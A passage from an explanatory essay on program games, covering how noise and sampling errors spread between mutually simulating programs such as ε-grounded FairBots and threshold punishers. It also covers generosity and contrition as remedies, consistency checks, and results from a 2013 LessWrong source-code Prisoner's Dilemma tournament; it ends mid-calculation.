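Muthukumar and Sahai prove that this holds much more widely. If a leader with two actions does best by mixing, and the payoff drops suddenly when the follower changes response, then the ideal mixture earns less than the ideal payoff, by an amount that doesn't vanish as N grows. A mixture slightly inside the region where the follower responds favourably comes close to the ideal payoff. Its distance from the boundary should shrink as N grows, but more slowly than 1/√N, so that the chance of a misreading still falls towards zero. Ann's shrinking tolerance margin followed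 the same rule, except that here the observed player provides the margin.

The experiments used random security games in which a defender protects one of five targets. On average, the ideal mixture performed far worse than the adjusted one, even with very many observations. The gap between the adjusted mixture's payoff and the ideal payoff shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations.

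Misreadings can also help the leader. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a follower that misjudges the mixture can only hurt itself. In one such game, the leader earns 0.75 on average against a follower with a single observation, and 0.5 against one that knows the mixture. But Muthukumar and Sahai prove that when the follower has N observations, even the best mixture beats the ideal payoff by at most an amount proportional to 1/√N. A leader therefore has little to gain from trying to mislead a follower that has many observations.

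The same reasoning applies to the trust game in which Bob should be greedy about half the time. Suppose his program randomises without running Ann's, and Ann's program runs his ten times and keeps the money if more than five runs are greedy. If Bob is greedy exactly half the time, Ann's program refuses him in 38% of games and he earns 1.87 on average. Being greedy only about 30% of the time cuts refusals to about 5% and raises his average payoff to 2.48.

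If Ann instead accepts up to seven greedy runs, Bob's best rate is about 49%. She refuses him in about 5% of games, and he earns 2.84. Ten runs give an unreliable estimate, and the cutoff determines whether Bob or Ann has to allow for that. Ann earns about 3.4 when Bob does and just over 3 when she does, so she has little reason to offer the more tolerant rule unless Bob can insist on it.

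## How mutual mirroring turns small errors into lasting retaliation

If Ann's program defects by mistake and Bob's program never runs hers, Bob loses 3 in that game and nothing else happens. But if Bob's program does run Ann's, it may copy the mistaken defection, and Ann's program may then copy that. Two programs that each err in one call out of a hundred can end up defecting half the time.

### Tit for tat within a single decision

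The ε-grounded FairBot plays tit for tat within one chain of calls. The innermost call, which cooperates without running anyone, corresponds to round 1. The call that started it copies its result and corresponds to round 2, and so on up to the real game, which is the last round. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld describes this as an instantaneous tit for tat.

The matching repeated game has no fixed length. After each round it stops with probability ε, so it lasts 1/ε rounds on average. For their programs with shared random numbers, Cooper and colleagues prove that

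expected payoff in the program game = ε × expected total payoff in the repeated game.

The single FairBot gives the same result in the Prisoner's Dilemma where each player either gives the other 3 or keeps 1. Suppose ε = 0.1 and Ann plays tit for tat against someone who always defects. She earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the nine further rounds expected, for a total of 9. Her opponent earns 4 in the first round and 9 over the rest, for a total of 13. Multiplying these totals by 0.1 gives 0.9 and 1.3, exactly what Ann's FairBot and a constant defector earn in the program game.

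Oesterheld's 2018 paper proves that programs built in this way inherit properties of the strategy they are based on. One is exploitability, which measures how much more an opponent can earn than the player. A constant defector takes a lead of 4 over tit for tat in the first round and never extends it. In the program game, this lead shrinks to 0.4.

The weaknesses carry over too. Axelrod (2001), in *Tit-for-tat Strategies*, writes that tit for tat does well against many other strategies if the same players are likely enough to meet again, but that it reacts too strongly to misunderstandings. Suppose both players use it and Ann defects by mistake in round 3:

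| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | C | C | **D** | C | D | C |
| **Bob** | C | C | C | D | C | D |

The players now take turns defecting indefinitely. If Ann makes another mistake in round 6, both will defect in every round from then on.

In the program game, nobody sees this alternation, because only one action per player counts. If the real game corresponds to round 5, Ann's program runs Bob's at round 4, which runs hers at round 3, and her real action copies the mistake. If it corresponds to round 6, her program runs Bob's at round 5, which runs hers at round 4, and her real action doesn't copy the mistake.

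### Two copiers that sometimes err

Suppose Ann and Bob both submit an ε-grounded FairBot with the same ε, but each program has a fault. Whenever it should copy its opponent, it defects instead with probability η (eta), whatever the run returned. It makes no mistake when it cooperates without running its opponent.

Let q be the probability that a call cooperates. This can happen in two ways. Either the call cooperates at once, with probability ε, or it runs the opponent, makes no mistake and copies a cooperative run. Therefore

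q = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − η)q,

and solving for q gives

q = ε / (ε + η − εη).

Each call in the chain, starting with the real game, either cooperates outright, errs, or copies the call below it. The first call to cooperate outright or err decides the outcome, because all the calls above it only copy. If ε and η are equal, outright cooperation and error are about equally likely to come first.

The table shows how often each program cooperates for different error rates. The last column recalls what a constant defector earns against either program.

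| ε | η = 0.1% | η = 1% | η = 5% | Constant defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.2% | 2.50 |
| 10% | 99.1% | 91.7% | 69.0% | 1.30 |
| 5% | 98.1% | 84.0% | 51.3% | 1.15 |
| 1% | 91.0% | 50.3% | 16.8% | 1.03 |
| 0.1% | 50.0% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 1.00 |

Without errors, the only drawback of a smaller ε seemed to be a longer running time, and it made the program harder to exploit. With errors, a smaller ε also reduces cooperation, because a longer chain contains more opportunities for a mistake. When errors are much rarer than outright cooperation, each program defects about η/ε of the time. At ε = 5% and η = 0.1%, each program defects almost nineteen times as often as it errs.

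At ε = η = 1%, a chain contains 99 copying calls on average. If every chain had exactly 99, only 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 37% would be error-free. The actual figure is 50% because chain lengths vary widely and many chains end early. Each player earns about 2.01 on average instead of 3. Ann's and Bob's chains use separate random numbers, so both programs cooperate in a quarter of games, both defect in another quarter, and in the remaining half one player gives 3 to an opponent who gives nothing.

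One faulty program is enough to cause much of this damage. Suppose that only Ann's program errs, again with ε = η = 1%. If a and b are the cooperation probabilities of her program and Bob's, then

a = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × b

b = 0.01 + 0.99 × a.

Both programs cooperate about 67% of the time. Errors can now occur only at every other call, so the effect is roughly the same as if both programs erred half as often. Bob's program makes no errors, but it still defects a third of the time because it copies the other program's behavior.

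Bob could do much better by submitting a program that always cooperates instead of one that copies Ann. Ann's faulty program would then cooperate 99% of the time, and he would earn 2.97. Two faulty FairBots therefore don't form an equilibrium, although two working ones do. But if Bob always cooperates, Ann can earn 4 by switching to constant defection, so his gain lasts only as long as she keeps her program.

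### Errors in both directions

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit for tat's performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat*, describes the result by saying that two noisy tit-for-tat players earn the same average payoff as someone who flips a coin. She checked this by simulating 500-round matches at many levels of noise, and the average scores agreed.

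In the running example, such players would earn 2 each, almost the same as the two FairBots at ε = η = 1%. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the errors differ. In Glynatsi's matches, noise flips actions in either direction, so it sometimes turns a defection into cooperation and ends retaliation that an earlier error began. In the long run the two kinds of flip balance, and each player cooperates half the time. If the FairBots' errors also went both ways, they would cooperate 67% of the time at ε = η = 1%, and this would fall towards 50% as ε shrank. Because their errors only produce defections, their cooperation falls towards zero instead.

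The claim about arbitrarily low noise also needs a long enough game. With flips at rate η, the chance that a tit-for-tat player cooperates in round t is

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ᵗ.

If η is 0.1%, the players still cooperate about 82% of the time on average over 500 rounds. In an endless game, this average would fall to a half, however small η was. In the program game, the chain has an average length of 1/ε, so very rare errors do very little harm. Ann can therefore tolerate some errors as long as ε is well above the error rate. She can set ε that high in this game because her program deters defection for any ε below about two thirds.

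### Where the errors come from

Sampling isn't the source of η, since a one-run copier cooperates exactly as often as the program it runs. The errors must come from somewhere else, such as:

- a time limit that makes the program defect when a run takes too long
- a fault in the program or in the computer that runs it
- a rule in one program that makes it defect occasionally on purpose, as when the players have agreed on a mixture
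- loose interpretation, since Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could be prompts that large language models interpret, and a model might now and then misapply its instructions.

It also matters where the error occurs, because these programs can retaliate only against errors that appear when they run the opponent's code. Suppose Bob's program always chooses correctly, but the machine that carries out his final choice garbles it 1% of the time. This fault never appears when opponents run his program, so nobody retaliates, and he defects in 1% of games. In a repeated game, the same fault would start a cycle of retaliation, because the opponent would see the garbled move.

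The formula assumes that every copying call has the same independent chance of an error. Time limits don't fit this assumption because they mainly affect long chains. Other faults may have a chance to occur at each call. The compiler that Oesterheld suggested to save time would also reduce the opportunities for such a fault from 99 to one, because it works out the result without making all the calls.

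### Strategies with a longer memory

The FairBot can react to only one action by its opponent. Filan points out in the interview that this rules out two well-known strategies for repeated games. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action if the opponent cooperated and otherwise switches. Cooper and colleagues' programs can play both because they run both players' programs at several earlier time steps.

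These strategies respond very differently to errors. Suppose that ε = η = 1%, both programs see the same record of earlier steps, and the programs at step 1 make no errors. If both play grim trigger, and a player's own mistakes also set it off, each cooperates only about 34% of the time, less often than two FairBots would, because one error by either player ends cooperation at all later steps.

If Ann and Bob play win-stay, lose-shift, each defects only about 3% of the time. After Ann's mistaken defection, Bob switches to defection because she defected, and Ann defects again because he cooperated. Both then switch back to cooperation because both defected, two steps after the mistake. In the running example, this rule still deters a constant defector. It cooperates with him about every other step, so he earns about 2.5, less than the 3 he could get by cooperating.

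### Threshold punishers tip over

Copiers pass errors on unchanged, but threshold punishers can either repair them or make them worse. Suppose Ann and Bob both submit programs that work out their time step in advance and cooperate at step 1. At each later step, they run the other program ten times at the step before, with independent random numbers, and cooperate if at least nine runs do. If the opponent cooperates with probability p at one step, a program at the next step cooperates with probability

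F(p) = p¹⁰ + 10p⁹(1 − p).

Now suppose that something lowers cooperation at one step to 98% or 97%, and that nothing goes wrong afterwards.

| Steps later | Starting from 98% | Starting from 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 96.5% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 93.0% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 84.7% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 53.2% |
| 6 | 100.0% | 1.8% |

The tipping point is a cooperation rate of about 97.5%, and a difference of one percentage point around it determines whether the programs return to full cooperation or stop cooperating almost entirely. If each run defects with a small probability x, the nine-of-ten rule punishes with a probability of roughly 45x². When x is 1%, the programs defect less than half as often at the next step, and the error dies away. When x is 5%, they defect 8.6% of the time at the next step, and defections increase with each step after that.

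Constant noise pushes the programs towards this point at every step. If each program also defects by mistake with probability η from step 2 onwards, cooperation can settle at a level p only if

(1 − η) × F(p) = p.

F(p) exceeds p by at most 0.6% of p, at p = 80/81. If η is more than about 0.6%, the equation has no solution other than zero, and cooperation eventually disappears. With errors of 0.5%, the programs settle at 99.3% cooperation. With errors of 1%, they still cooperate 95% of the time at step 7, but 77% at step 9, 28% at step 10 and almost never from step 11 on.

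A collapse this slow may never happen in practice, because a program at step 11 would need more than 11 billion runs. Higher noise speeds up the collapse enough to make it feasible. With errors of 3%, cooperation falls to 51% by step 5, which takes 11,110 runs.

Noise of this size can arise even when neither program is faulty. Suppose the players agree that each program may defect at random 5% of the time. A nine-of-ten rule would mistakenly punish such a program in 8.6% of games if that program never ran its opponent's code. When both programs use the rule, each one's mistaken punishments add to the defections the other detects, and the agreement breaks down completely.

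### More tolerance, more exploitation

Requiring two cooperative runs out of three gives very different results. The probability of cooperating at the next step is now

F(p) = 3p² − 2p³,

and its tipping point is at 50%. To find how much constant noise it survives, divide (1 − η)F(p) = p by p:

(1 − η)(3p − 2p²) = 1.

The largest value of 3p − 2p² is 9/8, at p = 3/4, so the equation has a solution as long as 1 − η is at least 8/9. The rule can therefore sustain cooperation at error rates up to 1/9, or about 11%. It settles at 99.0% cooperation when the error rate is 1%, and at 83% when it is 10%.

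The table compares several cutoffs. The last column gives the most Bob can gain over full cooperation by defecting occasionally, if his program never runs Ann's.

| Cooperates if at least | Tipping point | Largest survivable error rate | Bob's largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 runs cooperate | none above 0% | 50% | 0.083 |
| 2 of 3 runs cooperate | 50% | 11.1% | 0.029 |
| 8 of 10 runs cooperate | 87% | 4.3% | 0.022 |
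| 9 of 10 runs cooperate | 97.5% | 0.6% | 0.002 |
| 10 of 10 runs cooperate | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Each step towards a stricter rule leaves Bob less to gain and makes cooperation easier to destroy. But the two-of-three rule lets Bob gain only 0.007 more than the eight-of-ten rule does, while it tolerates more than twice as much noise and needs less than a third as many runs at each step. The strictest rule leaves him nothing to gain, but under it a single source of error anywhere, however small, eventually ends all cooperation.

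If Ann expects errors of 1%, the nine-of-ten rule is a poor choice unless the nesting stays shallow. If she switched to two out of three, Bob could gain at most about 0.03 a game, whereas each player would lose up to 2 in a collapse.

### Forgiving some defections

Copiers have no cutoff to relax, but they can be generous. Suppose each FairBot, after a run that returns Defect, cooperates anyway with probability g. The fault can still strike afterwards. If d is the probability that a call defects, then

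d = (1 − ε)[η + (1 − η)(1 − g)d],

because a call that runs the opponent defects either through its own fault or because it copies a defection without forgiving it. Solving for d gives

d = (1 − ε)η / [1 − (1 − ε)(1 − η)(1 − g)].

With ε = η = 1%, a little generosity makes a large difference.

| Generosity (g) | Each program defects | Each player earns | Constant defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
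| 0% | 49.7% | 2.01 | 1.03 |
| 1% | 33.3% | 2.33 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 2.83 | 1.32 |
| 30% | 3.2% | 2.94 | 1.91 |
| 60% | 1.6% | 2.97 | 2.79 |

A program that forgives one observed defection in ten cuts its own defections from about 50% to about 8%. Without forgiveness, calls copy an error up the chain until it reaches the real game. A 10% chance of forgiveness at each copying call stops the error after about ten calls on average, if the chain is long enough. Raising the forgiveness rate from 10% to 60% adds only about 0.14 to what each player earns, because most of the remaining defections are new errors, which forgiveness cannot undo. The same increase more than doubles what a constant defector earns.

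In the AXRP interview, Filan asks whether a program could build this generosity into ε. In a game with two actions, it can. A program that cooperates outright 1% of the time and forgives 10% of defections treats an opponent almost exactly like one that cooperates outright 10.9% of the time and never forgives. The version with the larger ε does slightly better, because the fault can't occur when a program cooperates without running its opponent. Two such programs defect 7.6% of the time, and their chains average about nine calls instead of 100.

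Oesterheld replies that a program could also be slightly more cooperative than its opponent without randomizing, which matters in games with degrees of cooperation. Suppose each player can contribute any share of the full amount, and each program copies the share it observes and adds ten percentage points, up to 100%. After an error lowers one contribution to zero, the next contributions are 10%, 20% and so on, until the programs are back at 100% ten steps later. With ε = η = 1%, the average shortfall is about 5%, less than with random forgiveness of 10%.

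But Bob can exploit the rule that adds ten points, because Ann's program stops responding once he reaches 90%. If he always contributes 90%, her program always contributes 100%, and he earns 3.1 instead of 3. He can't exploit random forgiveness this way. If he cooperates 90% of the time, a working copier with 10% generosity cooperates about 91% of the time, and he earns only about 2.83.

### How much generosity is safe

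Molander found that some unconditional generosity can repair tit for tat without exposing the player to exploitation. How much is safe depends on the payoffs. Suppose Ann's copier forgives with probability g and Bob considers defecting slightly more often. Each percentage point that he adds gains him 0.01. It raises Ann's chance of defecting by (1 − ε)(1 − η)(1 − g) points, and each of those points loses him 0.03. Ann's program deters him as long as

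3(1 − ε)(1 − η)(1 − g) ≥ 1.

With ε = η = 1%, this holds for g up to 66%, and the limit approaches two thirds as ε and η shrink towards zero. Generosity of 10%, which already repairs most of the damage, is well below this limit.

The same limit applies to generous tit for tat in a long repeated game, where Bob has two obvious ways to take advantage of it:

- He can defect once and then return to cooperation. He gains 1 in that round and loses 3 in the next if Ann doesn't forgive him, so g must be at most 2/3.
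- He can defect in every round. He then earns 4 when Ann forgives and 1 when she doesn't, or 1 + 3g on average. This is no better than the 3 he gets from cooperation as long as g is at most 2/3.

The two limits coincide here because each player's choice adds a separate amount to the payoffs, but they differ in many studies of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A common choice of payoffs is 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. With these payoffs, defecting once gains Bob 2 and loses him 3 if Ann doesn't forgive, which limits g to 1/3. Constant defection earns him 1 + 4g, which limits g only to 1/2. Ann therefore has to keep g within 1/3, half the limit in the running example.

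Frozen Evolution's *Generous Tit for Tat*, a popular account, puts the strategy's forgiveness rate at 30% and credits it to Nowak and Sigmund (1992). That rate is just below the limit of 1/3 for the common payoffs, and less than half the limit in the running example. A programmer who used it in a different game could easily forgive too little or too much. For example, if the payoff for defecting alone were 5.5 instead of 5, the limit would fall to 1/6, and a program that forgave 30% of defections would encourage more of them.

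The value of generosity also depends on the other strategies in the population. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulation, 100 strategies competed, and the more successful ones became more common. At first the strategy closest to constant defection seemed certain to win because it exploited the more cooperative ones. Then a strategy close to tit for tat spread. Much later, generous tit for tat replaced it and drove all the others to extinction. Against constant defectors, forgiveness only lowers a program's score. In the running example, a copier with ε = η = 1% and no generosity earns 0.99 against a constant defector, and one with 10% generosity earns 0.89. Against a copy of itself, the generous program earns 0.83 more than the strict one, so it does better overall unless constant defectors outnumber the copiers by more than eight to one.

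## Telling a punishment from a first defection

Suppose Ann's program runs Bob's program and sees it defect. Bob's program may have defected first or may have been punishing someone else's defection. If it was punishing a defection and Ann's program punishes it in turn, Ann's program retaliates against a player who followed the rules. Generosity makes this mistake less likely, but only by forgiving first defections as often as punishments.

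An observer can't tell which program defected first by counting defections. In the earlier example with two copiers and ε = η = 1%, where only Ann's program had a fault, hers cooperated 66.7% of the time and Bob's 67.0%. An observer would need more than 400,000 runs of a program to tell which of these two rates it has, with a 1% risk of error either way. Even then, the program that defects more often isn't necessarily the one that defected first, because a threshold punisher can defect more often than the program it punishes.

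### A game in which Ann has to know who started

Cooper and colleagues give an example with three players, here Ann, Bob and Carol.

- Bob and Carol can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8.
- Ann can leave things as they are, or she can take 3 from either Bob or Carol and give it to the other. Her choice doesn't affect her own payoff.

If Bob and Carol cooperate and Ann does nothing, everyone gets 6. If Bob then defects, he gains 5 and the other two lose 3 each. Carol can reduce his payoff by 3 by defecting as well, and Ann can reduce it by another 3. Both punishments are needed to deter him, because either one alone takes away less than the 5 he gained.

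Once Bob and Carol have both defected, the payoffs depend on Ann:

| Ann's choice | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 3 from Bob | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Take 3 from Carol | 0 | 11 | 5 |

If Bob defected first and Carol was punishing him, Ann should take 3 from Bob, which leaves him worse off than if he had cooperated. If she takes 3 from Carol instead, Bob gets 11, the same as if nobody had punished him.

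### Why one random run fails

Ann's program can't run both opponents' programs each time, because the runs might multiply without end. Suppose it picks Bob or Carol at random, runs that player's program once, and punishes the player if the program defects. Bob's and Carol's programs run each other and copy what they see. Let ε be small enough to ignore.

If Bob defects with probability q, Carol's program copies him and also defects with probability q. Ann's program then punishes Bob with probability q/2 and Carol with probability q/2. For Bob, these cancel out on average, since he loses 3 in the first case and receives 3 in the second. Only Carol's punishment remains, so he gains

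5q − 3q = 2q.

Ann could run Bob's program more often than Carol's. If she ran only his, defecting would gain him 5q but lose him 6q in punishments, which would leave him worse off. But Carol could then defect safely. Bob's program would copy her defection, and Ann's program would detect his, take 3 from him and give it to Carol.

In general, let ρ be the chance that Ann's program runs Bob's rather than Carol's. Bob's defections cost him 3q through Carol and 3ρq through Ann, but Ann's mistaken punishments of Carol give him back 3(1 − ρ)q. His total loss is 6ρq, so deterring him requires

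6ρ ≥ 5,

or ρ of at least 5/6. By the same argument, deterring Carol requires 1 − ρ to be at least 5/6, and both can't hold at once. Punishing the player that Ann's program didn't run fails in the same way, with the two conditions exchanged. Cooper and colleagues show that no other rule based on a single run works either.

### When everyone can be punished together

The cause of a defection matters less in the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, where each cooperator gives 1 to everyone and each defector keeps 2. In that game, a program could run one randomly chosen opponent and copy its move. Cooper and colleagues mention that the programs can also form a ring, in which Ann's program runs Bob's, Bob's runs Carol's, and Carol's runs Ann's.

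Suppose Ann defects with probability q. Carol's program copies her defection with probability (1 − ε)q. Bob's program never runs Ann's, but it copies Carol's punishment, so it defects with probability (1 − ε)²q. Ann gains q from her own defections and loses 1 for each defection by the others, so defecting doesn't pay as long as

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² ≥ 1,

which holds for ε up to about 38%.

Bob's program retaliates against Carol even though she was only punishing Ann. The mistake is useful in this game because without it Ann would gain q and lose only (1 − ε)q, leaving her a small profit. The drawback is that Bob and Carol also lose when Ann defects. If she always defects and ε is tiny, all three players get about 2 instead of 3.

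### Reading the order from the time steps

In the game where Ann has to pick out the culprit, programs that fix their time step first can solve the problem by running all the players at several earlier steps, which shows the order of their moves. For example, Ann's program might find that Bob's defected at step 3 while Carol's cooperated, and that both defected at step 4.

In the equilibrium that Cooper and colleagues describe, Ann punishes whoever defected first, while Bob and Carol defect once anyone has. If Bob defects with probability q, each of the other two notices with a probability of at least q(1 − ε). His gain is then at most

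5q − 6q(1 − ε),

so defecting doesn't pay if ε is below 1/6. Ann and Carol notice independently of each other, but that does no harm here because each player's choice adds a separate amount to the payoffs.

The record gives the right order because all its runs draw on one list of random numbers, so Carol's program at step 4 reacted to the same run of Bob's program at step 3 that Ann's program sees. But Ann needs independent samples to estimate probabilities, and each run of Carol's program then reacts to its own sample of Bob's. Ann's program may therefore see Carol's defect at step 4 even though every run of Bob's that it has seen at step 3 cooperated.

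The effect can occur with only two players. Suppose Ann and Bob allow each other's programs to defect at random 5% of the time at step 1. At later steps, each program runs the other's previous step ten times and punishes if two or more runs defect. Bob's program at step 2 then punishes Ann's 8.6% of the time by chance. When Ann's program at step 3 runs Bob's step 2 ten times, two or more runs produce these punishments 21% of the time, and her program punishes him for them.

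### Replaying the opponent's decision

The sampling program that Cooper and colleagues sketch therefore includes a consistency check. The players have an agreed program, and the check compares each defection with what that program would have done in the same position. Applied to Bob, it works as follows:

1. Ann's program runs Bob's on a list of random numbers that it has prepared, and notes the action.
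2. It works out which runs the agreed program would start if it received the same list.
3. It carries out these runs. Wherever the agreed program for Bob would appear in them, it uses the program that Bob actually submitted.
4. It gives the results to the agreed program and compares the action that follows with the action Bob's program took.

Suppose Bob's program defects at step 2. If the replay shows enough defections by Ann's program at step 1 to justify punishment, the agreed program would have defected too, so Bob's program passes. If the replay shows only cooperation, Bob's program has departed from the agreement. The substitution in the third step matters because other programs may respond differently to Bob's real program than to the agreed one, and the replay has to include their responses to the real one.

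In the two-player example above, a program that follows the agreement always passes the check, so Ann has no reason to punish Bob in any of the 21% of cases. The check can also recognize random defections that the agreement allows. If the agreed program defects whenever a certain number on its list is below 0.05, Ann's program can read that number because it supplied the list.

The check works only if the opponent takes all its random numbers from that list. If Bob's program gets randomness from somewhere else, such as a remote service, a replay with the same list may give a different result.

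The players also need to agree on a program, which brings back some of the fragility of comparing source code. Suppose the agreed program punishes if fewer than nine of ten runs cooperate, but Bob's accepts eight. If the program it observes defects 5% of the time, exactly eight runs cooperate in 7.5% of samples, and Bob's program then cooperates where the agreed one would punish. In the sketch, a single mismatch among Ann's samples marks Bob's program as inconsistent at that step. With ten samples, this would happen 54% of the time, even though his program differs from the agreed one only in being more lenient.

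Cooper and colleagues haven't proved that programs with this check form an equilibrium. Their conjecture about the scheme assumes that each player sees samples of the others' actions and also what each sampled player had observed.

### Accepting one punishment

Players of repeated games can also stop retaliation by keeping track of who is in the wrong. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, analyse a strategy called contrite tit for tat, which they credit to Robert Sugden's 1986 book *The Evolution of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*. It gives each player a standing, which is good or bad:

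- A player who cooperates is in good standing.
- A player who defects stays in good standing only if, in the previous round, that player was in good standing and the other was not.
- Any other defection puts the player in bad standing.

A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is in bad standing. Suppose Ann and Bob both play this way and Ann defects by mistake in round 3.

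| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | C | C | **D** (bad) | C | C |
| **Bob** | C | C | C | D (good) | C |

Bob punishes Ann once. She accepts it and cooperates, which restores her standing, and both cooperate again from round 5 on. Under ordinary tit for tat, she would have defected in response, and the two would have kept taking turns defecting. In the game where each player gives 3 or keeps 1, Ann gains 1 and then loses 3, while Bob loses 3 and then gains 1, so the mistake leaves each of them 2 worse off.

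Contrition doesn't make a player easier to exploit, because it applies only to the player's own mistakes. Someone who always defects stays in bad standing, so a contrite player never forgives them. In the student paper *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, Timmermans (2021) found by simulation that contrite tit for tat does about as well against itself as a generous version that forgives 20% of defections. He also argues, though not rigorously, that no strategy can exploit contrite tit for tat.

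Sugden's strategy is also evolutionarily stable when players occasionally make mistakes, meaning a small group using another strategy can't spread in a population that uses it. But Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that constant defection is also stable, so stability doesn't explain how contrition would get established. Simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues suggest that contrition can take over from defection. They started populations with constant defectors and let random new strategies appear. When the payoff for defecting alone was 5.5, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation, 79 of 100 populations ended up with contrite tit for tat or close variants of it. With a payoff of 3.5, 71 did.

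### Contrition among strangers

Contrition works less well if only one player is contrite. Suppose Ann is contrite and Bob plays ordinary tit for tat. If Ann defects by mistake, she accepts his punishment and the retaliation ends. If Bob defects by mistake, Ann punishes him, he copies her punishment, and she treats that as a new offence. A contrite player can end only the retaliation it started, whereas a generous player can also end retaliation the other player started.

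This helps to explain the results of *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod 1995), which compared generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift using tournaments, simulated evolution and theoretical analysis. The tournament environment consisted of 63 rules submitted to the second round of Axelrod's earlier competition. The program described in *TourExec-Doc* (Axelrod 1996) runs all of them with an adjustable amount of noise. Entrants had written the rules for a game without noise, so few were likely to handle mistakes well.

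Wu and Axelrod found that generous tit for tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit for tat did even better once the other players had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

### Programs that can't see their own mistakes

To be contrite, a player has to know that it made a mistake. Boerlijst and colleagues show that players who disagree about the facts can get stuck punishing each other. Suppose Ann wrongly believes that Bob defected in round 2. She punishes him in round 3, thinking she is in good standing. Bob sees an unprovoked defection and punishes her in round 4, which she takes for another offence. They keep alternating, each convinced that the other is in the wrong, and each earns 2 per round instead of 3. The same cycle begins if Ann defects by mistake but believes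 that she cooperated.

An ε-grounded FairBot can't be contrite, because it runs only its opponent. That run shows Bob's punishment but not the defection by FairBot's own program that caused it. Programs that fix their time step first can do better, since they also run themselves at earlier steps. If two contrite programs had the same record and ε = η = 1%, each would defect only about 2% of the time, once for each of its own errors and once for each of the other's. Two FairBots defect about half the time at these rates. Unlike generosity, contrition would reduce defection without letting a constant defector earn more than it does against a FairBot.

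Whether both programs get the same record depends on the kind of fault. A programming error that depends only on the code and the list of random numbers will recur in every run on that list. A fault in the computer may occur in one run but not another, so Ann's program might defect when Bob's runs it but cooperate when it runs itself on the same list. It would then find no mistake to be contrite about. Storing the result of each run would solve this within a single chain of simulations, because every later lookup would return the same action, even if it was a mistake.

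With independent samples, Ann's program can miss even a reproducible mistake, because it doesn't normally run itself on the lists that Bob's program used. The consistency check fixes this by having Ann's program replay Bob's decision. Ann's program then finds its own defection in the evidence that Bob's program acted on and can accept the punishment.

If no such replay is possible, a program can use win-stay, lose-shift instead. Boerlijst and colleagues show that two players who use it soon return to cooperation after one of them misperceives either player's move. But a constant defector earns far more against it than against a contrite program.

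## What tournaments and experiments show

All the false-alarm rates so far come from calculations. An experimenter could easily test them directly by having a threshold punisher play programs with known cooperation probabilities, changing only the number of runs, and counting how often it punishes programs that meet its standard. None of the tournaments and experiments described here measures how the number of runs affects false alarms. They do show how simulating programs fared against random ones, and how much occasional mistakes damage cooperation in repeated games.

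### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, members of the forum LessWrong entered 21 programs in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. Each program received its opponent's source code, could run it, and had to choose an action within a time limit. Alex Mennen reported in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) that the top three programs ignored the opponent's code and acted randomly. The winner defected 80% of the time, and the other two defected half the time.

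*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) takes this result as a sign of how fragile program analysis was. But much of the ranking was due to luck. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 points, a 4-point spread almost as large as the 5-point gap between first and fourth place. A reader later reran the tournament 100 times and published the average scores.

| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
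|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected 80% of the time, at random | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Cooperated half the time, at random | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Cooperated half the time, at random | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Ran its opponent, but defected in every original game | 34 | 36.15 |
| BloodyShrimp | Ran its opponent and tried to trick other simulators | 34 | 34.37 |
| Quinn | Defected except against the three constant cooperators | 33 | 37.08 |
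| HonoreDB | Tested its opponent twice, then copied it | 23 | 26.43 |

Luck had added between 3.5 and 6 points to the score of each of the three random leaders. On average, Quinn's and selbram's programs did better than any random program.

Both programs succeeded by defecting, so their success doesn't show that simulation worked well. Selbram's program was designed to copy its opponent's move only if the opponent passed a check meant to show that it was properly simulating selbram's program in turn. Selbram expected many such opponents and a good deal of mutual cooperation, but the program never cooperated in the original tournament. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so that a program that ran it twice would exceed the time limit. Because almost constant defection did so well against these 21 entries, the tournament is poor evidence about how well simulation can deter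 defection.

### Sampling a random opponent

In the discussion, one of the higher-placed entrants explained how simulators went wrong against random programs. A random program may seem worth cooperating with in a simulation and then defect in the real game. A program that simulates its opponent once and copies the simulated move will cooperate while the opponent defects in a quarter of its games against a coin-flipping program.

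These errors are missed detections, not false alarms. The three leading random programs cooperated half the time or less, and their moves did not depend on their opponents, so defecting against them was the best response. Measuring false alarms would have required including programs that usually cooperated but occasionally defected at random.

HonoreDB's program is the one entry whose author describes repeating the same test. It ran its opponent twice against a disguised program that always defects. If the opponent cooperated both times, it looked exploitable, and HonoreDB's program defected. Otherwise the program copied its opponent's move. A coin-flipper cooperates in both tests a quarter of the time, so HonoreDB's program would cooperate with it in

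3/4 × 1/2 = 37.5%

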